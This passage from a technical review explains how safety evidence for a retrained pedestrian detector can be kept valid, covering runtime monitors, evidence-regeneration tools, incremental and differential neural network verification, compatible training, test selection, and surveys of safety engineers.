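| Coverage report | Road type, daylight, distance | Every part of the domain has at least 200 images |
| Test results | Weights, test images, camera | The upper limit on the miss rate is at most 2% |
| Timing test | Architecture, hardware, frame rate | The longest processing time is at most the time between frames |

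Suppose the detector needs up to 40 milliseconds per image and the camera delivers 20 images a second. The time between frames is 50 milliseconds, so the timing condition is true. If the manufacturer then switches to a camera that delivers 30 images a second, the time between frames falls to 33 milliseconds and the condition becomes false. A query for the tag "frame rate" finds the timing test, and evaluating the condition shows that the old result no longer supports TIME.

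The work needed to restore TIME depends on the fix. The engineers could skip every second image, which would leave 67 milliseconds for each remaining image, but they would have to check that the brake controller can work with 15 images a second. They could install a faster computer and repeat the tests on the new hardware. If they chose a smaller network, they would have to train it and gather new evidence for MISS and ROBUST as well as TIME.

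After the same change of camera, a condition can pass on outdated evidence. In the earlier test with 1,000 pedestrians, the upper limit on the new detector's miss rate was about 1.4%. The program compares this stored figure with 2% and finds the condition true, even though the test used images from the old camera. The new camera may show colours differently or add more noise in low sun. To prevent this error, the condition must also require the camera, weights and operating domain in the test to match those in the car. A person still has to think of every such requirement, so the method speeds up checking but depends on the same knowledge as trace links.

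### Monitors derived from assumptions

Queries and impact analyses begin after someone has reported a change. In the transfer assurance process of Picardi and colleagues, a monitor in the vehicle can also start the analysis. The team first builds the component and its safety case with AMLAS. It then examines the evidence, assumptions, context and justifications in the argument for conditions that would invalidate it if they changed. For each such condition, it decides what to measure, which sensor to use and when to raise an alarm, and it records the reasons. The researchers suggest monitors such as these:

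| What the safety case relies on | What the monitor could check |
|---|---|
| The speech recogniser will hear adult voices, as in training | Whether a voice is not an adult's |
| The road-sign classifier works up to a known level of fog | Moisture in the air |
| False readings of speed-limit signs are rare | Whether the car reports a 30 mph sign on a British motorway, where one is unlikely |
| The detector follows real pedestrians | Whether a reported person vanishes or jumps to an implausible position |
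| The car seldom needs human help | How often it hands control back to the driver |

Such monitors are useful because a car in service usually has no labels to show whether the detector was right. The team can compare sensors instead. Picardi and colleagues give the example of a farm drone whose camera has six channels, each with its own analysis. When channels 1, 3 and 4 predict a certain outcome, channel 2 agrees with probability 0.98. In 1,000 such cases, about 20 disagreements would be normal, but 60 would suggest something has changed. However, if a change caused the same error in every channel, they might still agree.

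A monitor can fail if it relies on the component it is checking. For example, a safety case assumes that an object classifier has an accuracy of 0.87 and encounters a certain class of object once in 10 hours. To detect a change in this rate, the monitor counts how often the classifier reports the class. Suppose, for simplicity, that 0.87 is the share of these objects the classifier recognises and that it never reports one by mistake. In 1,000 hours it encounters 100 of these objects, reports 87 and misses 13. If it later encounters 150 in the same time but recognises only 58% of them, it again reports 87. The monitor detects no change, although the misses have risen from 13 to 63. A count from a different sensor would avoid this problem.

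An alarm does not identify the cause either. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a review of 44 studies, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) describe a method that uses a map of causes and effects to trace a shift in the data to its likely source, such as a processing error or a seasonal change. The source matters for assurance because retraining is the wrong response to a processing error and would make the test results out of date for no benefit.

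After an alarm, engineers assess its impact on the safety case. Picardi and colleagues do not expect this step to be automated, because it requires an understanding of the safety case and of why the monitor exists. The engineers record their reasoning in an impact report and choose a response. They may be able to keep the model and restrict its use, for example by not allowing the car to operate in fog, in which case they narrow the scope of the safety case to match. If the component performs badly on a subclass of objects, they might collect more data, label the subclass separately or exclude it from the scope. The researchers acknowledge that no guidance exists for choosing between these options. They illustrate the process with examples but do not report a trial of it.

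### Retraining only part of the network

When a team has to retrain a model, Picardi and colleagues want it to choose a method that also limits the assurance work. They draw on transfer learning, in which large parts of a network keep their weights and training changes only some of the layers. If engineers identify a new subclass, they might collect a small set of images and relabel some existing ones. The engineers would have to justify this new data work, but Picardi and colleagues suggest that the historic data and the "frozen" portions of the model may not need further assurance.

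The suggestion is reasonable for historic data that the team has not relabelled and that still belong to the operating domain. It is harder to defend for the frozen layers. Their weights are unchanged, but MISS and ROBUST are claims about the whole detector, and the new layers can use the frozen layers' outputs differently.

The detector computes *g*(*h*(*x*)), where *x* is an image, *h* is the frozen early layers and *g* is the later layers that the team retrains. In a toy version, *h* reduces each image to two numbers, *a* for the outline of a person and *b* for the texture of their clothes. A clear image of one pedestrian gives (*a*, *b*) = (4, 4). Blur leaves the outline intact but weakens the texture, so the blurred image gives (4, 1). The detector reports a pedestrian if its score is at least 3.

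| Version | Score | Clear image | Blurred image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.75*a* + 0.25*b* | 4 | 3.25, detected |
| Retrained | 0.25*a* + 0.75*b* | 4 | 1.75, missed |

Both versions give the clear image the same score, and *h* has not changed. But the new detector misses the blurred pedestrian because it relies more on texture. The old robustness results would be wrong for this detector.

Experiments with image classifiers show that freezing layers sometimes preserves robustness. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019), researchers took networks trained to withstand small malicious changes to an image, reset the last layers, and retrained only those on ordinary images. The paper reports that robustness did not fall, and rose slightly in one case. When the researchers retrained more of the network, both accuracy and robustness dropped drastically, according to *Opportunities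 and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a survey that describes the experiment.

*On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) criticizes the earlier evidence for this result because it came from a single model. Its own experiments match the toy example in showing that the robustness of the frozen features depends on which combinations of them the final classifier uses. Retraining the classifier could noticeably improve accuracy on ordinary images while reducing robustness by even more.

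"Frozen" layers may also change. Many networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales intermediate values using a running average and spread estimated from the data. A training program can keep updating these statistics even when the weights are fixed. *CARTL* (2021) treats freezing the weights and freezing the statistics as separate choices, and found that selectively freezing the normalisation layers made the resulting models more robust, usually with little loss of accuracy. Before relying on frozen layers, an engineer should check that both the weights and the stored statistics are unchanged.

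The team could try to preserve some assurance by making a separate claim about *h*. In the toy example, blur moves the pair (*a*, *b*) by a distance of 3. A score with coefficients *w* can then change by at most ‖*w*‖ × 3, where ‖*w*‖ is the Euclidean length of *w*. For both versions this is √(0.75² + 0.25²) × 3 ≈ 2.4. The clear image exceeds the threshold by only 1, so the limit cannot guarantee detection in either version, even though the old one does detect the blurred pedestrian. A claim about the frozen layers must allow for every way the later layers might use their output, so it may be too weak to replace a test. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) instead certifies the model's behaviour over a region of weights and keeps the update within that region.

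Picardi and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had no strategy for the partial assurance of incrementally trained models, and planned to develop one from AMLAS. The problem was still open in late 2026. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an update may need only local reassessment if it preserves the component's contract with the rest of the system, but say researchers still have to develop principled rules for this. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) states that transferring a robot's capability does not establish that the safety evidence transfers with it, and calls for evidence for the complete combination of components before release. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), about systems that learn to predict their surroundings, likewise treats whether an adaptation succeeds and whether an earlier safety claim still holds as separate questions. It reports little direct evidence for automatic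 recertification, and recommends testing the updated system on fixed ordinary and difficult cases, then running it in a trial where it does not have full control.

Freezing layers thus gives the team reason to expect fewer changes in behaviour, but does not justify omitting the miss-rate and robustness tests. It may still be worthwhile if the team needs less new data or can repeat those tests easily.

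### Producing the evidence again

If a computer can repeat the tests overnight, engineers have less need to prove that old results are still valid. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir et al., 2024) demonstrates this on a car that parks itself. The Evidential Tool Bus (ETB) is a program that runs other tools and builds an assurance argument from their results. Engineers write the argument in Datalog, a logic language whose rules state that one thing holds if certain others do. The top rule, G1, requires valid requirements (G2), safe components (G3) and a safe complete system (G4). Further rules divide these goals into smaller ones until each depends on a tool.

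One such tool is OpenSBT, which searches a simulator for traffic situations in which the car behaves dangerously. It takes the system, the specifications and the operating domain as inputs, and outputs the dangerous situations and recordings of them. ETB runs the tools in order and either returns a complete set of supported claims or identifies the step that failed.

Because every rule lists its inputs and outputs, ETB can determine what a change affects. Suppose the engineers change the requirements. Goal G7 translates the requirements into formal specifications, which other goals use.

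| Goals | Connection to the change | Does ETB repeat them? |
|---|---|---|
| G1, G2, G6, G7 | They use the requirements directly | Always |
| G3, G4, G8, G9, G10 | They use the specifications from G7 | Only if the specifications come out different |

If someone improves the wording of a requirement, the specifications may stay the same, and ETB then need not rerun the component tests. This is more precise than following links to everything that might depend on the requirements. The published list of affected goals appears incomplete. In the Datalog program, the goals for system tests and runtime monitoring (G11 to G13) also take the specifications as input, so they belong in the lower row too.

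Under the same rules, which parts must be redone after a detector is retrained depends on what the engineers declare. The training and test data are inputs to G1, G3 and G8, but not to G11, the simulated test of the complete car. If the team registers only a change to the data, the rules do not require ETB to repeat that test, even though the retrained detector may make the car brake differently. The team must therefore also register a changed system. The OpenSBT example identifies the system by a file path, which stays the same if someone saves the new model under the old name, so a hash would be a safer identifier.

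The paper's printed code for connecting OpenSBT to ETB also contains a mistake. It reads both the specifications and the operating domain from the second input, although the operating domain is the third. If engineers used this code, changing the operating domain would trigger a new test that ignored the change, and the results would look up to date. The mistake may be only in the printed version, but it shows why the connecting code needs checking as carefully as the tools.

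The study is a demonstration on selected tools. Engineers still have to write and check the Datalog program by hand, which Sorokin and colleagues consider manageable for simple arguments but harder for comprehensive ones. They did not examine how much confidence the evidence deserves, for example how likely OpenSBT is to miss a dangerous situation. This matters because a test can be inadequate even if it is repeated after every retraining.

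### Choosing what to renew first

Some evidence takes people weeks to produce, so the team needs to know which results to renew and in what order. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose labelling the argument to show this. During design, engineers estimate how much effort it would take to regenerate each item of evidence. After an update or a persistent alarm, they collect the changes, the monitor logs and the incident reports, and classify the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain. They rank the invalid and uncertain claims as candidates for renewal, based on effort and importance to safety, and decide whether each needs a proof, a simulation or a manual review.

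Even if every test is necessary, the team can use the time estimates to choose a faster order. Suppose that a robustness test takes 2 days and 30% of retrained detectors fail it, while a miss-rate test takes 20 days and 20% fail. Suppose also that the failures are independent and the team stops as soon as a detector fails. With the robustness test first, the expected time is 2 + 0.7 × 20 = 16 days. In the opposite order it is 20 + 0.8 × 2 = 21.6 days. A detector that passes both tests takes 22 days in either order.

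Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design phase of their framework, and demonstrate it on a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot must follow a fixed route, slow down when radiation rises and stop when it becomes critical. Engineers write properties such as "the robot never enters a forbidden zone", and a program called PRISM calculates the probability that a model of the robot satisfies them. Whenever someone saves the properties file, a plugin runs PRISM again and generates a GSN argument with one claim per property, each supported by PRISM's result for that property.

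People still add the cost and monitoring labels by hand after the plugin generates the argument, and they would have to add them again after each regeneration unless the software preserves them. They also link the results of a second verification tool by hand. Classifying claims as valid, invalid or uncertain is not yet automated, and the researchers leave learned components to future work. The robot's rules for slowing down and stopping are ordinary logic that engineers can model completely, but a model of the detector would have to represent its responses to millions of possible images.

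*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) presents a further advance for robots of this kind, a method that generates formal properties from requirements written in restricted English, checks them with several verification tools and inserts the results into the assurance argument. If a requirement changes, a person has to express it in the restricted language, but the rest of the update can run automatically. The researchers evaluated the method on several robotic case studies. The evidence comes from models of the software, so the method does not solve the problem of obtaining evidence about a trained network.

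### Evidence from the training pipeline

Data scientists usually train and test a network with their own scripts, while safety engineers maintain the argument in another tool. Copying results between the two takes time and makes it easy to cite the wrong version. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with pyAC, a framework that lets data scientists produce the evidence in Jupyter notebooks, which combine text, code and output. pyAC stores claims together with measures, such as detecting wrong labels, and "blueprints" that contain the steps for carrying out those measures.

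Jöckel and colleagues illustrate the notebook approach with labels for pictures of traffic signs. The notebook uses a technique called confident learning to find labels that are probably wrong, and a person checks and corrects them. The notebook also records the versions of the data and model, and the data scientist adds a conclusion about how the result supports the claim. A safety engineer can then attach the exported notebook to the larger argument. When a new version of the data arrives, the data scientist can run the same steps again, but must also reconsider the conclusion, because a sentence such as "the remaining label errors are acceptable" may not be true of the new data. Jöckel and colleagues do not test whether the approach saves work or prevents mistakes.

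Data Version Control (DVC), a tool for managing data and training steps, reruns a step only if its definition or one of its declared inputs or settings has changed, and otherwise reuses the earlier result. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) extends this idea to assurance. Each check produces a record containing the measurement, a pass or fail result, an expiry date, who or what ran the check, and fingerprints of the artefacts used, the policy in force and the context. A separate policy lists the mandatory checks for each level of risk. The proposed release gate is "fail-closed", meaning it blocks a release unless the required evidence is valid.

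Retraining the pedestrian detector with a new random seed would change the fingerprint of its weights, so the gate would reject the old miss-rate result. It could still accept the old timing result if the timing check used only the architecture, library and hardware, and the record had not expired. The design is also meant to stop a team from presenting evidence from another deployment, or from declaring a lower level of risk to avoid checks.

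Nirujan and colleagues found many prototypes among their 44 studies of such production mechanisms, but fewer demonstrations of long-term use in production. A basic uncertainty is whether developers declare everything a step reads. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* examines this by replaying 714 public DVC pipelines. An omission can easily lead the gate to accept an outdated result. For example, the miss-rate test might read the detector's confidence threshold from an undeclared settings file. If an engineer raises the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 to reduce false alarms, the detector misses more people, but the gate still accepts the old result because the fingerprints of the weights, test images and test program are unchanged.

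## Carrying proofs and test results over to a retrained model

A release gate that compares fingerprints rejects every result about the old weights, even if the new weights behave almost identically. To keep such a result, engineers need evidence that it also holds for the new weights, and the most convincing evidence would be a mathematical proof.

### Proofs about a network

Formal verification of a network *f* means proving that every input in a chosen set *X* gives an output in a permitted set *Y*:

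for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) is in *Y*

For the ROBUST claim, *X* could contain every version of a street picture in which no pixel is more than 2% brighter or darker than in the original, and *Y* every score high enough for a detection. There are too many versions to test one by one, so a verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, uses the range of each pixel to calculate the range of values at each layer. Functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, make this difficult. If a neuron's range includes both negative and positive numbers, the verifier can either approximate, which makes the later ranges too wide, or treat the two cases separately. Thirty such neurons allow more than a billion combinations of cases.

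A toy detector shows what engineers might keep from such a proof. Its only input, *x*, is the strength of a blur, from 0 to 1. It has two neurons, *a* and *b*, and reports a pedestrian if the score is at least 3. All the values are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them.

| | Old network | Range | Retrained network | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 4 − *x* | 3 to 4 | 3.9 − 1.1*x* | 2.8 to 3.9 |
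| *b* | 2 − *x* | 1 to 2 | 2 − 1.1*x* | 0.9 to 2 |
| Score | *a* + *b* | 4 to 6 | 0.9*a* + *b* | 3.42 to 5.51 |

The old score never falls below 4, so the claim holds with a margin of 1.

### Reusing the bounds on each layer

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, keep the ranges that the old proof established for each layer. They check each layer of the new network separately, testing whether all inputs within the layer's old range produce outputs within the next old range. If every layer passes, the original claim holds for the new weights.

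This works only if the old ranges have some slack. In the toy detector, the retrained *a* can fall to 2.8, below the old minimum of 3. But the old claim requires only a score of 3, so the engineers could have stored looser bounds, such as *a* ≥ 2.7 and *b* ≥ 0.8. The new first layer stays within these bounds. For any values within them, the new last layer gives at least 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.8 = 3.23, so the proof carries over.

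If one layer fails, the verifier can widen its range and recalculate the following layers until the values fit the old ranges again. In the worst case, it has to verify the whole network again. The new network may still be safe even if a layer fails. For example, retraining might produce *a* = 2 − *x* and *b* = 4 − *x*, which swaps the two neurons. With the old last layer, every score would stay the same, but *a* would violate its stored bound.

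Cheng and Yan tried the method on a one-tenth-scale model car that follows a lane by camera. They froze the convolutional layers, which process the picture first, and fine-tuned the rest to produce four successive versions. Checking the new weights took between 4% and 38% of the original verification time. These figures count only the slowest check, so they assume that the checks run in parallel. The proof covers only the layers after the convolutional ones, so it applies to ranges of intermediate values rather than ranges of pictures.

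The same paper considers a wider input set with unchanged weights. One method uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. Suppose this limit is 100, the old outputs lie between 1 and 8, and outputs from −10 to 10 are safe. If every new input is within 0.02 of an old one, the output can move by at most 2, so it stays between −1 and 10. At a distance of 0.03, the upper bound would be 11 and the argument would fail. Because the method tolerates only small input changes, it might extend a daytime proof to slightly darker afternoons, but it will not extend it to night.

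### Reusing the case splits

A verifier that splits a problem into cases builds a tree of the splits. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that starts from the old network's tree when it verifies the new one. IVAN removes splits that helped little and gives priority to those that helped most. It then recalculates every remaining case with the new weights, so the result is as reliable as a verification from scratch, even if the old tree suits the new network badly and verification takes longer.

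The researchers tested IVAN on networks with 300 to 9,508 neurons, after rounding the weights to 16 or 8 bits. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch on networks that classify digits and small photographs, and 3.8 times as fast on aircraft collision-avoidance networks. In the best case it was 43 times as fast, because the tree shrank from 345 nodes to 28.

Ugare and colleagues also changed every weight at random. With changes of 2%, IVAN was still 1.3 to 2 times as fast as the ordinary verifier. With changes of 10%, it was slower for four of the five networks. They point out that even the 2% change is larger overall than the changes compression and fine-tuning usually make.

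If only the last layer changes, the largest change that the old tree tolerates can be calculated in advance. For a single score, this limit is the margin of the old proof divided by the greatest length of the vector that enters the last layer. In the toy detector, it is 1/√(4² + 2²) ≈ 0.22. Changing the output weights from (1, 1) to (0.9, 1) is a change of length 0.1, which is below this limit, so the old proof would still work if the first layer were frozen.

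Later work has not removed the need for similar weights. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes incremental verification as a technique for networks with the same architecture and similar parameters. Two studies from 2026 address the easier problem of answering many related questions about one unchanged network. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) store and reuse combinations of cases the verifier has ruled out. This made two kinds of analysis 1.35 and 1.92 times as fast, but their proof that the reuse is sound requires the network to stay the same.

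Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) find in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that an existing method for reusing stored intermediate ranges sometimes makes verification up to 14% slower. Comparing ranges wastes time when few new questions fit the stored ranges. Their own tool first samples 200 questions per image and switches reuse off if it is unlikely to save time. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the existing method. If savings are this modest with identical weights, a team has little reason to expect much more after retraining.

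Suppose the evidence for ROBUST included proofs for 200 street pictures, each taking ten minutes. Repeating them would take 33 hours, or 14 hours with a 2.4-fold speed-up. The speed-up would not help with MISS, because nobody can define the set of all pictures of pedestrians in daylight precisely enough for a verifier.

### Certifying a range of weights in advance

*Provably Safe Model Updates* presents a framework that, before any retraining, searches for the largest region of weights around the current ones in which every network meets the requirement. In the toy detector with its old first layer, *a* is at least 3 and *b* is at least 1, so if both output weights are at least 0.75, the score is at least 0.75 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 3. If later training proposes the weights (0.6, 1.1), which would allow a score of 2.9, the method moves them to the nearest permitted pair, (0.75, 1.1).

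The guarantee does not depend on the new data or the training algorithm. The requirement can also be an average error rate, with an allowance for the limited number of test examples, so the method could in principle support MISS as well as ROBUST. It does not guarantee that the updated model will handle the new data well, and a small certified region may prevent the improvement the team wanted from retraining. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the framework to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. It notes that simple interval bounds become looser as networks get deeper, which shrinks the certified region. For a deep pedestrian detector, the region might be too small to be useful.

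### Bounding the difference between two networks

Instead of proving the claim again, engineers can try to prove that the new network's output stays close to the old one's. If the old output cleared its lower limit by a safety margin *m*, and the new output is never *m* or more below the old one, the new output clears the limit too.

Subtracting the two networks' output ranges can overstate how much their scores differ, because it compares scores at different levels of blur. In the toy detector, the old score lies between 4 and 6 and the new one between 3.42 and 5.51, so subtraction gives a largest possible drop of 6 − 3.42 = 2.58. That is more than the margin of 1, so the claim does not carry over with this bound. However, the 6 is the old score without blur, and the 3.42 is the new score with full blur. By the same calculation, even two identical copies of the old network would appear to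 differ by up to 2.

*ReluDiff* (2020) introduced a better method, which pairs the neurons of the two networks and follows the differences layer by layer. For the toy detector:

1. The old *a* exceeds the new one by 0.1 + 0.1*x*, which is between 0.1 and 0.2.
2. The old *b* exceeds the new one by 0.1*x*, which is between 0 and 0.1.
3. The difference in score is 0.1 × old *a* + 0.9 × (difference in *a*) + (difference in *b*).
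4. These three terms lie between 0.3 and 0.4, 0.09 and 0.18, and 0 and 0.1, so the total is between 0.39 and 0.68.

The new score is therefore at least 4 − 0.68 = 3.32, and the claim carries over. In an example from *NeuroDiff* (2020), a successor to ReluDiff, subtracting the two networks' separately computed ranges gives a difference between −21.83 and 21.12, while the layer-by-layer method gives one between −3.11 and 2.56. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) shows that the method can prove a difference of exactly zero for identical networks.

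*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) tested a newer tool, VeryDiff, on networks with some neurons or weights removed (pruned). The digit classifiers in one set, with up to 3,072 hidden neurons, lost 21% or 51% of their weights and were then trained further. The researchers checked 3,200 times whether the outputs stayed within 1.0 of the originals over a small region of inputs. VeryDiff proved this in 484 cases, compared with 106 when they switched off the layer-by-layer differences. It found counterexamples in 310 cases and left the rest undecided.

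The method did not help to prove that two classifiers always choose the same class. When the old network's two leading classes are almost tied, a tiny difference between the networks can reverse their order. Teuber and colleagues therefore require the networks to choose the same class only where the old network is confident. A confidence of at least 90% means that the leading output exceeds every other by at least ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. If no output can change by more than 1, the lead shrinks by at most 2, so the class stays the same.

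They checked this property on small networks that classify particle collisions, again after pruning and brief retraining. VeryDiff proved it in 77 of 1,600 cases, compared with 18 for a leading general verifier. Where both succeeded, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times as fast. It found a counterexample in 1,427 cases, though some of these networks had lost much of their accuracy. In another set of networks, VeryDiff's advantage shrank as the weights moved further apart. It was also smaller with four hidden layers than with two.

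Such proofs also depend on the tools. Teuber and colleagues acknowledge that the available equivalence verifiers do not treat computer rounding in a principled way. In 13 cases, another verifier, Marabou, reported a false counterexample, which the researchers regard as a possible bug. An assurance argument that relies on a verifier should therefore link to the verifier's version, as with the timing tool in the reactor example.

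A difference bound could even let the team carry over the result of the miss-rate test. Suppose the detector reports a pedestrian at a score of 0.4, and a proof shows that retraining lowers no pedestrian's score by more than 0.1. The retrained detector then still detects everyone the old one scored at 0.5 or more. The team can recount the old test, treating anyone below 0.5 as missed. With 1,000 pedestrians, MISS allows at most 12 misses. The old detector missed 10, so the result carries over if no more than two others scored between 0.4 and 0.5. The team has to set the 0.1 bound before looking at the scores. The main obstacle is the proof, which would have to cover every picture in the operating domain.

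### Small changes and full retraining

Rounding, pruning and fine-tuning all start from the old weights, and most of the results above depend on that. If a team retrains from scratch with a new random seed, the new neurons may not correspond to the old ones, as in the toy example with *a* and *b* swapped. Stored bounds will then usually fail, the old case splits will be poorly chosen, and pairing old neurons with new ones will produce large differences. None of the experiments above tested retraining from scratch.

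After full retraining, the old and new models are often not equivalent, so a faster verifier would not solve the whole problem. Even training the same network twice leads to negative flips, so no sound method can prove that two such classifiers always agree. A claim limited to inputs with a large margin may still be true, but the researchers have proved such claims only for small networks. A detector like SMIRK's applies its weights at many positions in the image, so it has far more neurons than the networks in these studies.

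Proof reuse is therefore most useful after the team has chosen a model. In the stop-sign example, engineers could use a difference bound to show that the robustness results still hold after they compress the weights for the car's computer. After full retraining, the team should plan to produce new evidence for both MISS and ROBUST.

### Training the new model to agree with the old one

A team can also train the new model in a way that makes regressions less likely. Yan and colleagues call this positive-congruent training. Their method, focal distillation, adds a penalty to the usual loss when the new model's outputs differ from the old one's. The penalty is heavier on images that the old model classified correctly, so the new model can still depart from most of the old model's mistakes. For example, if the weight is 6 for images the old model got right and 1 for the others, a difference of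 0.5 adds 3 to the loss in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

They also found fewer negative flips when the old model was an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are combined. Running several networks in a car would take more computing time, so *ELODI* (2022) aims for an ensemble's low flip rate with a single network.

*MUSCLE* (2024) extends compatible training to language models by training an adapter for the new version. In one update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the negative flip rate fell from 10.3% to 6.1%. Accuracy also rose, from 72.9% to 79.5%, so part of the reduction may reflect a better model. In an update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, the flip rate on a test of everyday reasoning rose slightly, from 3.1% to 3.3%. The method helped most when the two versions had similar accuracy, which is also when ordinary updates caused the most flips.

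*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* presents a more recent method for models that gain new classes. It adjusts the outputs during training to preserve the old classes' margins, and the new model learns from both the old model and a reference model trained on all the classes. The method significantly reduced negative flips on two collections of photographs, but a team using it has to train the reference model and tune the adjustment. For robustness, Angioni and colleagues fine-tune the new model on maliciously altered images while constraining it to keep resisting the alterations that the old model withstood.

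With any of these methods, the team would still have to run the full tests for MISS and ROBUST. The method might save work afterwards, because there could be fewer negative flips to inspect and fewer versions rejected for doing worse on children. The old model also becomes an input to training, so the provenance record must identify it. If someone later finds a fault in the old model, an impact analysis should cover the new one too.

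### Choosing which tests to repeat

After changing ordinary software, engineers often rerun only the tests that the change could affect. A tool selects these tests by recording which code each test depends on. If a test never uses the changed code, directly or indirectly, its result should be the same.

This method does not help select tests for a retrained network. If the tool tracks only source code, it selects no tests, because the code is unchanged. If it also tracks the weights file, it selects every test that runs the network. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* that the safety of skipping a test then has to be measured, because code analysis cannot guarantee it.

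The researchers measured this with simulated robots that perform a task in four phases: reaching, grasping, lifting and placing, each with its own trained module. When one module changes, engineers can test it alone, which takes little computation, or run the whole sequence with every combination of modules that includes it. The researchers' selector tests the new module alone when it differs clearly from the old one, and runs the full sequence when the two are close.

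The selector matched the reference verdict on 39 of 48 updates, with half the effort of testing everything. Full testing matched it on only 36, partly because it allowed drops of up to five percentage points while the reference verdict allowed none. Measuring how differently the modules behaved, without running them on the task, did not identify the module that mattered most. The selector is a sensible way to allocate limited testing effort, but nine wrong verdicts in 48 are too many for a safety argument to rely on it alone.

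For the pedestrian detector, the team can safely skip tests that never run the network, such as tests of the brake controller with recorded detections. Skipping stored test images would save almost no time, because a computer can process 1,000 of them quickly. The main expenses are new labelled images and trials with a complete car. A selector like the one for robots could help the team decide which trials to run first. If the new detector does clearly worse on the stored images, the team can reject it before booking a test track.

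For new images, a team could use a method such as *MetaSel* (2025), which selects test inputs for fine-tuned networks. Such methods typically pick inputs that the model is likely to get wrong, so that people label the most revealing ones. This is a good way to find faults, but the selected images are not a random sample. If the detector misses 9 of 149 pedestrians chosen for their difficulty, that 6% miss rate does not refute MISS. Nor would zero misses establish the 2% limit at 95% confidence. The team still needs independently chosen pedestrians to test the limit.

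## What studies of engineers and tools show

Most of the methods described so far come with an example their inventors chose. Studies of engineers at work are rarer, and the largest are about ordinary software. These studies are still relevant to retraining, because much of the work they describe involves requirements, tests and operating conditions, which learned components also have.

### A survey of safety engineers

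De la Vara, Borg and colleagues (2016) provide the broadest evidence in *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice*. They sent an online questionnaire to people who supply, check or request safety evidence, and received 97 valid responses from 28 countries and 16 application domains, of which aerospace was the most common. For each kind of artefact, they asked how often a change to it had led to an impact analysis, how often other changes had affected it, and how far tools had automated the analysis.

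The table's first two columns of figures give the share of respondents who answered "most projects" or "every project". The last column gives the share who analysed the effects of a change to each artefact entirely by hand, for example by reading documents and asking colleagues.

| Artefact | Its changes led to an impact analysis | Other changes affected it | Analysis fully manual |
|---|---|---|---|
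| Requirements | 62% | 45% | 40% |
| Source code | 54% | 49% | 32% |
| Safety analysis results | 54% | 42% | 41% |
| Test specifications | 52% | 49% | 39% |
| Results of manual reviews and checks | 41% | 51% | 56% |
| Safety case | 40% | 48% | 56% |
| Assumptions and operating conditions | 36% | 30% | 68% |

Assumptions and operating conditions had the least tool support of the 14 kinds of artefact in the survey. De la Vara and colleagues find this worrying, and cite the 1996 Ariane 5 rocket accident as an example of what can happen when engineers manage changes to such artefacts badly. The context of the pedestrian detector's top claim, "urban roads in daylight", is an artefact of this kind.

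The researchers also suspect that many companies do not update their safety cases properly. About 29% of respondents said that changes had affected the safety case in few projects or none. That figure alone is weak evidence, because changes affected the safety case about as often as they affected source code. Respondents who often analysed changes to other artefacts were not much more likely to report effects on the safety case, which is stronger evidence because a safety case consists largely of references to those artefacts. However, engineers may finish the other artefacts before they write the safety case, or the changes may have been too small to affect it.

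Respondents named 98 different tools. In-house tools were the most common for most kinds of artefact, and many people used Excel, Word or the requirements database DOORS. Yet half of the respondents said that insufficient tool support had been a problem in most or every project. The next most common problems were the difficulty of estimating how much work a change would cause (47%) and the number of artefacts to trace (41%). Trace links were too coarse for 38%, too few for 37% and too detailed for 16%. One respondent described links with no explanation, so nobody could tell whether a change had undermined the reason for them.

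More experienced respondents reported nearly as many difficulties as others, and those with more automation were only slightly less likely to complain about their tools. When a program lists everything a change might affect, the engineer still has to decide what to do about each item. The researchers think better tools would help with that decision too.

The answers date from late 2013 and early 2014. Most respondents came through LinkedIn groups and mailing lists, so the sample is not random, and the percentages depend on their memory of past projects. The 14 kinds of artefact do not include datasets or trained models. The survey is good evidence about the habits that safety engineers bring to a learned component, but it cannot show how they handle retraining.

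### How long an analysis takes

Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk, who wrote the survey with a fourth researcher, also interviewed engineers at a single company for *Practitioners’ Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016). They spoke to 14 people in Sweden and India, ten of them developers. The company makes industrial control systems with more than a million lines of code, some of it dating from the 1980s. Before changing the code, developers fill in a form with twelve questions, such as which files and documents the change affects and which tests it requires. The completed forms become part of the safety case.

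The researchers estimate that an engineer spends 50 to 100 hours a year on these analyses. Asked how long an average analysis takes, one person said five minutes, three said one or two hours, four said four to six hours, and three said one or two days. The annual total is hard to reconcile with the estimated frequency of about one analysis a week, since 50 to 100 hours over 45 working weeks would allow only one to two hours for each. One senior engineer estimated 20 analyses a year for bug fixes, which would allow two and a half to five hours each.

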